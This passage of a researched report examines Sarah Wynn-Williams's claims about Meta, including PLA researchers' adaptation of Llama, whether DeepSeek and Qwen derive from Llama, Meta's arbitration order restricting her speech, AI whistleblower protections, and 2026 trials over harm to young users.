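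The evidence that ChatBIT works well is weak. Cheung (2024), in *PRC Adapts Meta’s Llama for Military and Security AI Applications*, explains that its developers compared it with Vicuna-13B, a general chatbot also made from Llama, using scores that count how many words an answer shares with a reference answer. A model trained on military dialogues will naturally use more of the expected words. The developers also gave two sample questions on which ChatBIT did better, but two examples they chose themselves prove little. Vicuna answered one, about the US Army Research Laboratory, incorrectly and the other, about ways to evaluate weapons systems, only superficially.

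Chinese researchers used Llama in projects besides ChatBIT. Cheung found that researchers at AVIC, a state aircraft maker, had used Llama 2 to choose settings for jamming enemy radar. In simulation, this raised their measure of success by about 25 to 31%. Researchers at NORINCO, an arms manufacturer, explored using Llama 2 for simulated battles, and others studied Llama for police work. These research papers establish that Chinese military researchers worked with Llama, but not that China has deployed any of the systems.

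#### Whether the briefings had anything to do with it

The researchers did not need Meta's help to adapt Llama. One method Cheung describes, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), leaves the original weights alone and trains a small correction to them. If W is a square grid of weights with d rows and d columns, then

adapted weights = W + BA,

where B has d rows and r columns, A has r rows and d columns, and r is small. Training then has to set only 2dr numbers instead of d². The 13-billion-parameter Llama has d = 5,120. With r = 8, a typical choice, that makes 81,920 numbers instead of about 26.2 million, or 0.3%. A university laboratory can do this with a few graphics chips and published instructions.

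As part of Meta's defence, Joelle Pineau, then a vice president of AI research at the company, told Reuters that ChatBIT's 100,000 military dialogue records were "a drop in the ocean" beside the trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) used to train most models. She was right to doubt how much such a small set could add. But the researchers were also building on what Llama had learned from its own training, which is why people adapt an open-weight model instead of starting from nothing.

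The briefings that Wynn-Williams could know about also took place too early for anyone to learn from them how to build Llama. She left in August 2017, two months after Google researchers published the transformer, the basic design behind Llama and similar models. Meta's paper *LLaMA* (2023) credits three of the model's main design choices to work that outside researchers published in 2019, 2020 and 2021.

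A weaker version of her claim is that the briefings might have trained people or built relationships that helped Chinese AI in general. To support even that, someone would have to identify an official or engineer who attended and later worked on a Chinese AI project, and no published document does. China also had plenty of its own expertise. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology had counted 370 Chinese institutions whose researchers published on general AI. Open release is enough to explain ChatBIT without the briefings.

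#### What open release did contribute

Meta's licence prohibits military use, and the company told Reuters that any use by the PLA was "unauthorized". But it had few ways to enforce the ban. Cheung calls such restrictions "paper tigers". RSIS (2025), a Singapore school of international studies, makes the same point about Llama 3, since users who have a model can modify it for new purposes.

Even a narrower release might not have kept Llama from the PLA. Pomfret and Pang call ChatBIT's base model Llama 2, but the date they give, February 2023, is when Meta released the first Llama. Cheung's figure of one trillion training tokens also matches the first version. Meta had offered the first Llama's weights only to researchers who applied, but someone posted them online about a week later.

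It is less clear how much the PLA gained, because better Chinese models were soon available for free. *Qwen Technical Report* (Bai, Bai and colleagues, 2023) compares several models on C-Eval, a multiple-choice exam in Chinese on which guessing scores about 25%. The first Llama with 13 billion parameters scored 31.8%, and Llama 2 at the same size scored 41.4%. Alibaba's Qwen, with 14 billion, scored 72.1%. Alibaba had an interest in that result, but the gap is very large. By the time the ChatBIT paper came out in 2024, the researchers behind it could have downloaded a Chinese model that was much better at Chinese. Meta's spokesperson made a related argument at the time, citing China's heavy investment in AI and the many open models from China and the US.

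Three days after the Reuters story, Meta announced that it would make Llama available for US national security work. Fortune (2024) noted that this conflicted with the licence's ban on military applications. Meta could waive the ban for the US government but had no way to enforce it against the PLA.

### Are DeepSeek and Qwen built on Llama?

"Built on" can mean at least three things, and they differ in how much one developer gets from another:

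- **Copied design.** A developer uses the same plan for the network but trains it from the beginning. None of the first model's learned abilities carry over.
- **Reused weights.** A developer starts from the trained model and adapts it, as the ChatBIT researchers did. This is the strongest form of dependence.
- **Distillation.** A developer trains a model on another model's outputs, so that it copies some of the other's abilities. The two can have completely different designs.

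#### DeepSeek

DeepSeek's reasoning model R1, which drew worldwide attention in January 2025, is a further-trained version of DeepSeek-V3-Base, so the question is where V3 came from. The table combines figures from *LIMINAL* (2025), a study of how fast chips can run such models, with those in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) and Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025).

| | Llama 3 70B | Llama 3 405B | DeepSeek-V3 | Largest Qwen 3 |
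| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Layers | 80 | 126 | 61 | 94 |
| Attention heads | 64 | 128 | 128 | 64 |
| Total parameters | 70 billion | 405 billion | 671 billion | 235 billion |
| Parameters used for each token | All | All | 37 billion | 22 billion |

These differences matter because weights come in grids of fixed size. Llama 3 70B represents each token with 8,192 numbers and DeepSeek-V3 with 7,168, so a grid from one doesn't fit into the other. DeepSeek-V3 also divides most of its layers into many small "experts" and uses only a few for each token, and it compresses the information it keeps about earlier text. DeepSeek had already used both features in its previous model, V2. Both companies have published their weights, so anyone can confirm the differences.

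DeepSeek's account of its training also suggests that it didn't build V3 from another developer's weights. The company reports training V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, using 2.788 million hours of computing on Nvidia H800 chips. About 96% of those hours went into pre-training, the long first stage that a developer can largely skip by starting from someone else's weights. Outsiders can't verify the hours as easily as the model's design, but the two are consistent.

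Distillation is harder to rule out. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company says that it trained V3-Base only on ordinary web pages and e-books, without deliberately adding synthetic text. It concedes that some of those pages contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models, so V3 may have gained some abilities from them indirectly. The same could be true of text from Llama, though the paper names only OpenAI. Even then, V3 would be "built on" Llama only in a very weak sense.

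DeepSeek's first language model, which it described in January 2024, did largely follow Llama's design, as the company acknowledged. By V3, DeepSeek had replaced the most distinctive parts of that design.

#### The page Wynn-Williams cited

In her written answers, Wynn-Williams supports her claim about both Chinese models by citing an Amazon page entitled "Deploy DeepSeek-R1 distilled Llama models with Amazon Bedrock Custom Model Import". Such models exist, but they show the reverse of what she claimed. After training R1, DeepSeek used its outputs to train several smaller models, some of which started as Llama. *Enhancing Domain-Specific Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), which tested one of them, describes it as a distilled version of R1 on a Llama base.

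These smaller models are built directly on Llama, because they started from its weights. But their reasoning ability came from DeepSeek's R1, which existed first and did not depend on them. Someone who saw "DeepSeek" and "Llama" together in their names could easily think the ability had passed from Llama to R1, and this may be how the idea came to be "widely reported".

#### Qwen

Her claim has more support in Alibaba's case, at least in design. Bai and colleagues wrote in 2023 that they had "adopted the recent open-source approach" of Llama for the first Qwen, and they listed their changes. The two larger Qwen models had the same number of layers as the two smallest Llama models, so the shape of the network can't rule out reused weights here. But Qwen had a much larger vocabulary and extra terms in its attention layers, and the team described doing its own pre-training on up to 3 trillion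 tokens, three times what Cheung reports for the 13-billion-parameter Llama.

Qwen 3, the version Wynn-Williams named, still resembles Llama. Türkoğlu (2026), in *The novelty exposed*, compared their code in a widely used public library and found that Qwen 3's attention code differs from Llama's by two added lines, two changed lines and an optional switch. In the library, 47 model designs borrow code from Llama, more than from any other model.

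This is weaker evidence for her than it sounds, because code of this kind describes the network but contains none of its trained weights. Türkoğlu also warns that the analysis measures code reuse, not influence on design, partly because the library's maintainers now prefer to write each new model as an edit of an old one. Llama's design also combined other people's ideas. Meta's paper credits features to GPT-3, Google's PaLM and GPT-Neo, so a developer could have assembled much the same network without Llama, though it would have had to discover that the combination worked.

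According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report*, Alibaba's Qwen 3 models learned from 36 trillion tokens. Older Qwen models produced trillions of these by writing practice material or extracting text from documents, and Alibaba distilled the smaller Qwen 3 models from the larger ones. The report describes no use of Llama's weights or outputs. This is Alibaba's own account, and a company might not disclose such use, but Wynn-Williams offered no evidence against it.

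She also wrote that the Chinese models "would not be possible without Meta's Llama model". That claim is too strong even for Qwen. Llama did help a competitor, since it gave Alibaba a tested recipe and probably saved it time, but the ingredients were public.

Wynn-Williams also suggested that Meta might want to help China with AI because a strong Chinese model would let Meta present Llama as the American open alternative. When Hawley applied this idea to DeepSeek, Wynn-Williams agreed that it would put Meta "in a very strong position". The motive is a guess, and an obvious objection is that DeepSeek gave away a model that competed with Llama for developers, so Meta stood to lose users as well as gain a political argument.

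### Meta's later use of Chinese AI

Meta has since become more cautious about open release. In July 2025 Zuckerberg wrote that the company would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". In April 2026 Meta released Muse Spark, the first model from Wang's division, without publishing the weights, and said it hoped to open later versions. Withholding the weights gives Meta more control over who can adapt its best models, but Meta can't recall the copies of Llama people already have.

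Bloomberg reported in December 2025, citing unnamed people, that Meta was training a new model partly by distilling three other companies' open models: Alibaba's Qwen, Google's Gemma and OpenAI's gpt-oss. If the report is right, Meta was using a Chinese model, Qwen, to develop its own AI, as Wynn-Williams's argument implies Chinese developers do with Llama.

The same month, Meta agreed to buy Manus, a maker of AI agents that Chinese entrepreneurs had founded and later moved to Singapore. Press reports put the price at more than $2 billion. Meta said that Manus would no longer have Chinese owners or operate in China. China's commerce ministry opened a review in January 2026, and in April the country's main planning agency prohibited the purchase and told the parties to withdraw. Meta said the deal had complied with the law. In this case Beijing was trying to stop Chinese AI technology from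 reaching Meta.

Only the first of Wynn-Williams's three claims stands, and only as her account of briefings whose AI content nobody has documented. Chinese military researchers did use Llama, but they could because Meta had released it, and no evidence links their work to the briefings. The third claim is wrong about DeepSeek's main models and, for Qwen, is right only about the design. These mistakes do not make the internal documents on Project Aldrin less reliable, but they are a reason to give less weight to her statements about events after 2017.

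## 2025 and 2026: The order restricting what Wynn-Williams may say

Meta called Wynn-Williams's memoir false but did not sue her for libel. To win a libel case in the US, a company as prominent as Meta would have to prove that particular statements were false, and that she knew this or recklessly ignored the possibility. American courts also very rarely forbid speech before a trial. Meta instead relied on a 2017 contract that applies whether or not her statements are true.

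### The harassment allegations and her dismissal

Wynn-Williams alleges in her 2026 complaint that Joel Kaplan sexually harassed her after he became her manager in late 2014. Her evidence includes two emails. After securing approval for a new post on her team, Kaplan wrote to her, "Who is your sugar daddy?" In the other email, he promised to buy her "something nice" if she spent her budget responsibly. She also alleges that he rubbed against her from behind on a dance floor at a work event. She says a colleague confirmed hearing him call her "sultry" at the event, which supports her account of the evening but not of the physical contact. She further alleges that on a video call during her maternity leave, he kept asking where she was bleeding from after surgery. She accuses Sheryl Sandberg of harassment as well. Meta's general reply is that the book makes false accusations about its executives.

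The complaint also gives Wynn-Williams's account of the inquiry that Meta says cleared Kaplan. In 2016, compliance staff asked if she wanted them to investigate him, and she said no because she feared retaliation. Meta investigated him anyway. On 28 July 2017, while she was still gathering documents and names of witnesses, it emailed her that it had found no misconduct. Heidi Swartz, the head employment lawyer, told her that the investigators would still consider this material. Swartz dismissed her on 24 August, before Wynn-Williams had handed anything over. If that is right, Meta reached its finding without the evidence she was gathering, though her earlier reluctance may be part of the reason.

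Meta's spokesman Andy Stone said the company fired Wynn-Williams for "poor performance and toxic behavior". Wynn-Williams (2026) answers in *Motion to Vacate Interim Arbitration Award and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* that her reviews were above average throughout. She contradicts this in her own complaint, where she says Kaplan rated her "Meets Most Expectations" in February 2017, the lowest rating she had ever received. A year earlier she had received the highest rating open to her. So Meta had a poor review to cite, but it came from the man she accuses. She says that when she asked Kaplan for examples, he cited her slow replies during a maternity leave in which she had spent several days in a coma.

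### The severance agreement

Wynn-Williams signed the agreement on 7 September 2017, two weeks after her dismissal. Four of its terms matter here:

- She promised not to make "disparaging, critical or otherwise detrimental comments" about Meta, its staff, its products or her departure. This is a non-disparagement clause. It exempts good-faith opinions that she gives in later jobs, as long as they are not disparaging and use no confidential information.
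- Meta promised not to issue statements of the same kind about her.
- Both sides agreed to settle disputes by arbitration, a private procedure in which an arbitrator decides in place of a court.
- She gave up any money from a claim that a government agency might bring on her behalf.

In return she accepted $780,000, the figure Meta gave in court, according to Law360's *Facebook Whistleblower Fights For Right To Promote Memoir*. In her complaint, she emphasizes that her dismissal cancelled 13,167 shares she had not yet fully earned. They were worth about $2.2 million at the time and would be worth about $8 million today.

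Wynn-Williams says she signed under duress. She was still recovering from a nearly fatal childbirth and needed the health insurance. She had also paid over $329,000 of work expenses herself, including Zuckerberg's hotel rooms, and says Meta let her claim the money back only if she signed. By her figures, Meta then repaid $18,369.72 and refused the other $310,953.19.

Her best argument against the agreement concerns the expenses. An employer doesn't have to offer severance pay, so attaching conditions to it is normally lawful. But California requires employers to repay necessary work expenses whether or not the employee signs anything, so Meta may have made her sign in return for money it already owed her. However, she accepted the payment and, by her own account, kept to the agreement for years, which makes the agreement harder to undo.

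### An order made in her absence

Meta acted within days of her publisher announcing the book. Her court filings give this sequence for March 2025:

1. On 6 March Meta's lawyers wrote to the publisher, Macmillan, and its imprint Flatiron. They warned of a defamation claim and asked to review the book before publication. They did not mention the severance agreement.
2. On 7 March Meta began an arbitration against Wynn-Williams and both publishers. It asked for an emergency order to stop publication.
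3. On 11 March, the day the book came out in the US, an emergency arbitrator held a hearing. Wynn-Williams did not attend.
4. On 12 March the arbitrator issued the interim award, a temporary order restricting what she may say until the arbitration ends.
5. On 18 March she asked the same arbitrator to cancel it, and on 31 March he refused.

She says she missed the hearing because Meta sent notice only to a defunct email address from her 2017 staff contact card. Meta later delivered the award to her current email address and her home in London, so it had better ways to reach her. Her claim that Meta avoided them on purpose is an inference.

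The arbitrator could not stop the book. His authority came entirely from the severance agreement, and neither publisher had signed it. He could restrict only Wynn-Williams and people under her control, so Macmillan went on selling a book that its author may not promote. The award goes further than the clause it enforces:

| | 2017 clause | Interim award |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whom it restricts | Wynn-Williams | Also her agents, employees and lawyers, and anyone else she controls |
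| Critical comments about Meta | Banned, with an exception for some professional opinions | Banned, with the agreement's exceptions |
| Truth | Not mentioned | Irrelevant: the ban applies whether she believes a statement "true or false" |
| The book | Not mentioned | No promotion "on a book tour or otherwise" |
| Past comments | Not mentioned | She must retract them where she can |

Her motion overstates the difference between the award and the agreement by saying that the award bans critical comments "without limitation". The award's text, as quoted in her complaint, keeps the exceptions in sections 4 and 9 of the agreement. The bigger changes are the ban on promotion, a term the award does not define, and the demand for retractions.

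When the arbitrator refused to cancel the award, he also wrote that Wynn-Williams "is not permitted to engage in informal discussions with legislators" in the US and Europe, because they might repeat her allegations in public. She testified in the Senate nine days later. His reasoning would restrict almost any private conversation with a politician, which is surprising for a contract about public criticism.

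Meta's own promise not to disparage her has not restricted the company in a comparable way. Stone wrote about her "toxic behavior" and later posted the award online, and Swartz criticised her in a letter to Senator Grassley. Meta might argue that it was only responding to her earlier breach.

### The penalties and the silent appearance

Index on Censorship (2026), a free-speech organisation that gave her its Freedom to Publish award, reported that she risks a $50,000 fine if she publicises the book. Her motion shows that Meta is in fact asking for two separate kinds of payment:

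- **$50,000 for each breach of the 2017 clause**, as liquidated damages, a sum fixed in advance so that nobody has to prove an actual loss. Sixteen breaches would come to $800,000, more than her whole severance payment. Meta also wants punitive damages and some of her income from the book.
- **$1,500 for each alleged breach of the interim award**, plus legal fees and her income from the events in question. Meta requested these sanctions on 27 March 2026.

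The sanctions request concerned talks Wynn-Williams had given in Britain in February and March 2026, including the keynote at a conference for company lawyers. She says she told the organisers beforehand that she could not discuss Meta or the book, and that she spoke only about internet regulation, AI and digital warfare. One of Meta's lawyers attended at least one event to collect evidence. By her account, Meta objected to other people praising or selling the book and did not dispute her own remarks.

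A second arbitrator, who will decide the case itself, told her in March 2026 that she could speak about her professional subjects. In April he set a stricter test. According to her lawyers, he said she violates the award whenever she chooses to appear at an event where she should know that the book will be on sale and that her presence will probably encourage sales. Most literary festivals fit that description, but he declined to say how the test applied to the Hay Festival in Wales when her lawyers asked.

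Her lawyers asked the festival not to sell the book, and on 31 May she sat on stage for an hour without speaking. Even so, The Guardian's *Sales of Meta whistleblower’s memoir soar after Hay festival ‘silencing’* (2026) reports that UK sales rose 304.5% in a week. On 12 June Meta cited the increase when it asked for further sanctions and a list of her future appearances.

Meta has a point, since Wynn-Williams may well sell more books by sitting silently on stage than by giving a talk about regulation. But the audience was reacting to Meta's enforcement of the order. If she can break the order by sitting silently at an event that has agreed not to sell her book, her only safe course is to avoid public appearances. She had already declined to be honoured at a gala in Los Angeles because the organisers planned to give every guest a copy.

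### The federal lawsuit

On 25 June 2026 she sued Meta in federal court in San Francisco. She asked the judge to cancel the interim award and halt the arbitration, according to her lawyers' press release, *Meta Sued Over Surveillance and Gag Order Silencing Whistleblower Sarah Wynn-Williams* (Selendy Gay, 2026). At a hearing on 20 August, Meta replied that she had agreed to arbitrate such disputes when she accepted the $780,000. Meta starts from a strong position because American courts usually enforce arbitration agreements, and she was an experienced diplomat who knew what she was promising. She has several arguments for an exception.

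A **prior restraint** is an order that forbids speech before a court has found it unlawful. The First Amendment almost always rules out such orders, but it limits only the government, and both Meta and the arbitrator are private. Wynn-Williams's lawyers therefore rely on the rules of the American Arbitration Association, which the contract adopts. Those rules let an arbitrator grant only what a court could have granted, and they argue that no court could have issued this award. Meta's best answer is that people can validly promise to keep quiet. This argument is stronger for critical comments, which she did promise not to make, than for the undefined ban on "promoting" a book.

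**The Ending Forced Arbitration Act** of 2022 lets someone who alleges sexual harassment refuse to arbitrate a related case. A court must decide whether the law applies. The law covers only agreements signed before the dispute arose, which is a problem for her because she signed in September 2017, after the alleged harassment and after months of talks with Meta's lawyers about Kaplan. Her lawyers say the relevant dispute is the one about her disclosures, which began in 2025. Even if the judge agrees, Meta could argue that most of the book is about other things, such as China. But some courts have held that one harassment claim is enough to take a whole case out of arbitration.

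Her argument from **Meta's public statements** is weaker. In November 2018 the company said it would stop forcing employees to arbitrate harassment claims, and its head of personnel, Lori Goler, called the change "the right thing to do". Wynn-Williams says she relied on this when she decided to publish. But Meta was talking about claims that employees bring, and in this case Meta brought the claim. Her motion also says Meta promised not to enforce non-disparagement clauses "in any circumstances". The 2022 proxy statement it cites is narrower. It says Meta does not require staff to sign clauses that stop them "from discussing workplace conduct". That could help her defend the chapters on harassment, but it would hardly help with those on China.

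The judge may never rule on duress, because US courts normally let the arbitrator decide whether a whole contract is invalid and rule only on challenges to the arbitration clause itself. This is probably why she challenges the clause separately in her complaint, as well as the whole agreement.

The complaint also calls the terms unfair labour practices. According to her motion, the National Labor Relations Board struck down a milder Meta clause in 2024. But the relevant federal law does not protect supervisors, whom it defines partly by their use of "independent judgment" in matters such as hiring. That is presumably why the complaint says more than once that she could not use "her own independent judgment" to hire staff or approve budgets. This will be hard to argue because she was a director who led policy teams for two regions.

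#### Where the case stood in December 2026

No ruling from the August hearing appears to be public. The arbitrator had scheduled his own hearing on the merits for October, and its outcome isn't public either. Political Quarterly's *The Modern Memory Hole*, published on 2 December, describes her as still subject to the order.

The order does not silence her completely. On 26 November she gave the Orwell Lecture in London to nearly 1,000 people. According to *Emily Maitlis's diary* (Maitlis, 2026), she talked "around" what she had seen at Meta and said that an employment contract could now do what Orwell's Ministry of Truth did. In a *Guardian* essay the next day, which Wilkins quotes, she described the effect on her: "You start to rehearse sentences before you say them." Wilkins writes that she signed the clause when she joined the company, but it comes from the severance agreement.

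### How Meta treats its critics

The dispute is good evidence of how far Meta will go against a critic, because much of it is documented in Meta's own applications and in the award. Meta tried to stop a book one day after asking to read it, when its lawyers could say only that it "may contain false statements". A year later it asked for penalties over talks in which, as far as is known, Wynn-Williams never mentioned the company. In January 2025, two months before the arbitration, Meta had announced a renewed "commitment to free expression". Its actions do not strictly contradict that commitment, which concerned users' posts rather than employment contracts, but the contrast is striking.

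In August 2026 Meta also asked a federal judge to bar another Meta whistleblower from testifying at the states' trial, as a sanction for lost evidence. Law360's *Meta Loses 'Hail Mary' Sanctions Bid On Eve Of AGs' Trial* reports that the judge refused and called the request an obvious "Hail Mary attempt to eliminate a strong witness". Litigants often try to exclude damaging witnesses, so this request is less unusual than the interim award.

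Political Quarterly argues that such legal threats lead others to censor themselves. That is plausible, but nobody has measured it, and the evidence is mixed. Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage went public six months after the award, though they did so through Congress and regulators. Someone considering a book would have more reason to worry. The order has helped to sell *Careless People*, but that would do little to reassure an employee facing a claim of $50,000 per breach over an unknown book.

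None of this shows whether the memoir is accurate. Meta has repeatedly denied Wynn-Williams's disclosures, though she says it "does not and cannot deny the truth" of them and avoided a libel suit because it would lose. Meta had good reason to prefer arbitration even if the book is full of errors, because arbitration was faster and did not require proof of falsehood. Since no such proof was required, the interim award doesn't support Meta's claim that the book is false. According to her complaint, the award contains no findings about the book's content.

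### Could such a contract silence AI staff?

Maitlis asks what would happen to the next employee of Anthropic, Google or Meta who saw something they thought threatened humanity. The answer depends on where the person works, what their job is and, above all, whom they tell. Several US laws would override a contract like the one from 2017, each for certain disclosures only:

| Law | Who can use it | What they can report | To whom |
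| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SEC whistleblower rules | Anyone, including former staff | Possible securities violations | The SEC |
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act | Employees of listed companies | Suspected fraud on shareholders and securities violations | Federal agencies, Congress, managers |
| California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026 | Employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents | Catastrophic risks; breaches of the act | The state attorney general, federal authorities, certain colleagues |
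| California Labor Code, section 1102.5 | Employees in general | Suspected violations of any law | Government agencies, managers |
| California's Silenced No More Act, in force since January 2022 | Employees and people leaving a job | Harassment, discrimination and other unlawful acts at work | Anyone |
| New York Labor Law, section 740 | Current and former employees | Suspected violations; substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety | Public bodies, supervisors |

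The California AI act is the most specific. It bars developers of the most powerful models from using contracts to prevent protected reports and from retaliating against employees who make them. But it protects reports about catastrophic risks only if they come from staff whose job is to deal with those risks. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

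Suppose a safety test shows that a Meta model helps people make biological weapons, and managers decide to release it anyway. A researcher on the testing team in California could take the results to the attorney general, and no severance agreement could lawfully prevent that. To be protected, a product manager who saw the same results would have to argue that the release broke some law. If either left with a severance payment and a non-disparagement clause and then told a newspaper, the AI act would not protect them. The Silenced No More Act might, but only if they reasonably believed the release was unlawful. Releasing a dangerous model is not always unlawful, so Meta could use much the same procedure against them as it used against Wynn-Williams.

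She could not easily have used most of these laws. Her agreement is older than both of the newer California acts, and such laws normally apply only to later contracts. The SEC rules protected her 2024 complaint to the agency, but they do not cover a memoir. They also cast doubt on the term that denied her money from agencies' claims, because the SEC has fined other companies for making departing staff give up whistleblower rewards.

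A right to report also does not guarantee a quick or successful retaliation case. Attaullah Baig, the former WhatsApp security chief, could sue in open court because the Sarbanes-Oxley Act overrides arbitration clauses for retaliation claims like his. Law360's *Meta Wants Ex-WhatsApp Security Head's Suit Axed For Good* reports that he is on the fourth version of his complaint and that the court has rejected some of his theories. Meta argues that he still hasn't shown that the managers responsible knew of his reports.

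The California AI act has no similar exemption from arbitration, and federal arbitration law would probably override one if it did. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Grassley introduced in May 2025, would protect AI staff nationwide by cancelling any contract term that waives their rights or forces them into arbitration. Congress does not appear to have passed it. The bill covers only reports to regulators, Congress and employers, so even if it became law, an AI researcher with a contract like Wynn-Williams's would still take a risk by talking to a journalist.

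## 2026: What juries and the states' settlement established

Meta's lawyers can cross-examine witnesses in a lawsuit, which they could not do when Haugen, Béjar and the other former employees testified in Congress. Plaintiffs can also demand Meta's internal files through discovery, so the evidence isn't limited to what one employee chose to copy. By 2026 thousands of families, school districts and states were suing Meta over harm to young users. Three of these cases went to trial that year. Two, in New Mexico and Los Angeles, ended in jury verdicts, and the third, in Oakland, settled during the second week of trial.

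### Project Mercury

The most discussed evidence from discovery concerns an experiment called Project Mercury, which school districts suing Meta described in court filings made public in November 2025. According to Morris in *Allegations against Meta*, the project began in 2019 and its subjects included political polarisation, news habits and well-being.

Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025) reports that in 2020 Meta's scientists worked with Nielsen, a survey firm, to measure what happened when people stopped using Facebook. People who stopped for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness, and compared themselves with others less. Meta then called off further work and said internally that the "existing media narrative" about the company had tainted the negative results.

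An experiment like this can provide evidence of cause, which the surveys Haugen disclosed could not. If people are randomly assigned to quit Facebook or keep using it, the two groups should otherwise be alike, so a later difference in mood is probably an effect of quitting.

HackerNoon's *Meta accused of burying research that linked Facebook usage to teen depression* reports that Meta says it ended the study because the method was flawed, and that an employee privately insisted the evidence was valid. Meta's objection has some merit. People know whether they have quit Facebook, so someone who has read for years that it is bad for people may expect to feel better without it, and say so. A week is also short, and the results depend on self-reported feelings.

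But these flaws are a better reason to run an improved study than to stop. Meta could have kept people off Facebook for longer, or asked them beforehand what they expected. The result also fits the later testimony of the psychologist Jean Twenge, who said in New Mexico that experiments generally find people less lonely and depressed when they give up or cut down on social media.

In 2021 Meta responded to Haugen by arguing, correctly, that its surveys of teenagers could not show that Instagram caused harm. By then it had ended Mercury, an experiment designed to measure an effect of Facebook, and the school districts say it never published the result. According to Legal Reader, they also accuse Meta of having "lied to Congress about what it knew". The quoted passages don't show whether Zuckerberg had seen the result when he told Congress about the benefits of social apps in March 2021, and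 they contain nothing specific about teenagers or Instagram.

No jury has ruled on the school districts' claims. Reuters' *Meta settles first US case over school costs* (2026) reports that Meta settled with a Kentucky district on 21 May, less than four weeks before the districts' first trial.

### Whether lawyers' advice on research stayed secret

Sattizahn and Savage had told the Senate that Meta's lawyers shaped research on virtual reality, and the District of Columbia's attorney general used their testimony in a dispute over privileged documents. In October 2025 Judge Yvonne Williams of the District's Superior Court ruled against Meta under the crime-fraud exception, which removes privilege from legal advice that a client uses to further a crime or fraud. In her view, Meta's lawyers had advised researchers to block or remove parts of their work on harm to teenagers to limit the company's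 liability. Meta said these were routine lawyer-client conversations and that nobody had deleted any findings.

This ruling is the best support from any court for what Sattizahn and Savage said about lawyers, but it only determines who may see certain documents. To get them, the District had to meet a much lower standard of proof than it would need to win its case. The ruling did not establish that Meta committed fraud, and it does not resolve whether a supervisor ordered the deletion of the interview in Germany.

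Privilege came up again in August 2026, when the federal judge in Oakland raised concerns about how Meta was handling it, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*.

### The New Mexico verdict

New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, sued Meta in December 2023, after investigators posed as children on Facebook and Instagram and recorded the sexual solicitations they received. The suit, which is separate from the state's Cambridge Analytica case, was tried before a jury in Santa Fe from 2 February to 24 March 2026.

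Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act makes these cases hard to bring because it protects platforms from liability for what their users post. New Mexico therefore sued over how Meta itself had designed its apps and what it had told the public about them.

The jury had to decide whether particular statements about safety by Zuckerberg, Mosseri and Antigone Davis, Meta's global head of safety, misled users. Newsday (2026) reports that the jury also weighed how Meta's algorithms promoted harmful content, how common posts about teenage suicide were, and how poorly Meta had enforced its minimum age of 13. Meta's lawyers argued that the company disclosed the risks and worked to remove harmful content, but admitted that some got through.

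After less than a day of deliberation, the jury found that Meta had made false or misleading statements and engaged in "unconscionable" practices that took unfair advantage of children's inexperience. Meta said it disagreed and would appeal.

The penalty was $375 million, or 75,000 violations at the legal maximum of $5,000 each. *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (New Mexico First Judicial District Court, 2026) explains how the jury had to count violations. There was one for each person under 18 in New Mexico who used the platform because Meta had not properly informed them of the risks, or who would have stayed away if it had. The 75,000 is therefore an estimate of how many young people Meta misled, not how many it harmed. One juror said the number was a compromise. For comparison, about 195,000 New Mexicans aged 13 to 17 used Instagram in March 2024.

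The verdict is a much stronger result than anything the Senate hearings produced, because a jury heard both sides and decided that Meta had misled the public about children's safety. But the penalty was based on the number of people, not the number of statements, so it doesn't show whether the jury objected most to what Zuckerberg, Mosseri or Davis said.

#### The judge's ruling

In May Judge Bryan Biedscheid held a second trial, without a jury, on whether Meta had created a public nuisance, which in New Mexico means unreasonably interfering with a right of the general public. Meta's lawyers compared the company to a factory that pollutes the air, arguing that a court can make the owner stop the pollution but can't shut the factory. The judge accepted the comparison but used it against Meta, ruling on 6 August that the platforms were the factory, and that psychological harm to children and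 their sexual exploitation were the pollution.

He relied on several internal documents:

| Date | Document | Content |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2018 | Internal report | Autoplay, endless scrolling and unimportant notifications were "addictive-like" |
| June 2019 | Assessment of inappropriate contact with children on Instagram | 26% of the people Instagram recommended to "groomers" were teenagers |
| May 2020 | "Teen Fundamentals" presentation | Teenagers' attraction to novelty and reward makes them "very vulnerable" |
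| October 2020 | Staff chat | "People You May Know" led to 80% of the connections between adults and minors that broke Meta's rules |
| August 2022 | "Late Night Use" presentation | In one week, 18.3% of teenagers on Instagram showed behaviour associated with problematic use |
| June 2023 | "Youth Well-being" presentation | The ranking of what teenagers see is "especially driven by engagement terms" |

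Haugen inferred that "far more" 14-year-olds were addicted than the 5 to 6% who admitted to problematic use. Meta's 2022 figure is about three times as high, which gives her some support. But that figure counts behaviour associated with problematic use, while the earlier survey relied on self-reports, so the two percentages don't measure the same thing.

The 26% figure is alarming, but the ruling gives no equivalent figure for other adults, so it doesn't show how much more often the algorithm recommended teenagers to groomers than to them. Another internal test found that users who followed minors' accounts got recommendations for similar ones. Béjar had made the same point when he testified on 10 February, saying that the product was very good at connecting people with their interests, and that if the interest was little girls, it would be "really good at connecting you with little girls".

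The judge's findings also supported Béjar's argument that Meta's public prevalence figures, which give the share of views that go to rule-breaking posts, hid how often teenagers had bad experiences. The judge found that the enforcement reports containing these figures were "insufficient" to disclose the risks to young users or to correct Meta's misrepresentations. An expert had testified that the reports assess how well Meta handles the problems it can detect, rather than how common the problems are. The judge also noted that the reports were hard to find, since users had to open the app's menu, then the help section, then the community guidelines.

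#### Did social media cause the harm?

The judge found that Meta's platforms were "a cause of and substantial contributing factor to" a mental health crisis among young people in New Mexico.

Much of the statistical evidence came from Zachary Ward, an expert in health science, who analysed a 2023 survey of the state's pupils. Ward estimated that 21% of 11- to 17-year-olds with a mental health concern, or one in ten of the whole age group, would not have had it without social media. The two figures imply that nearly half the age group had at least one concern, so the category is broad.

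The standard formula for such an estimate shows what it depends on. If a fraction p of children use social media, and using it multiplies their risk by R, then

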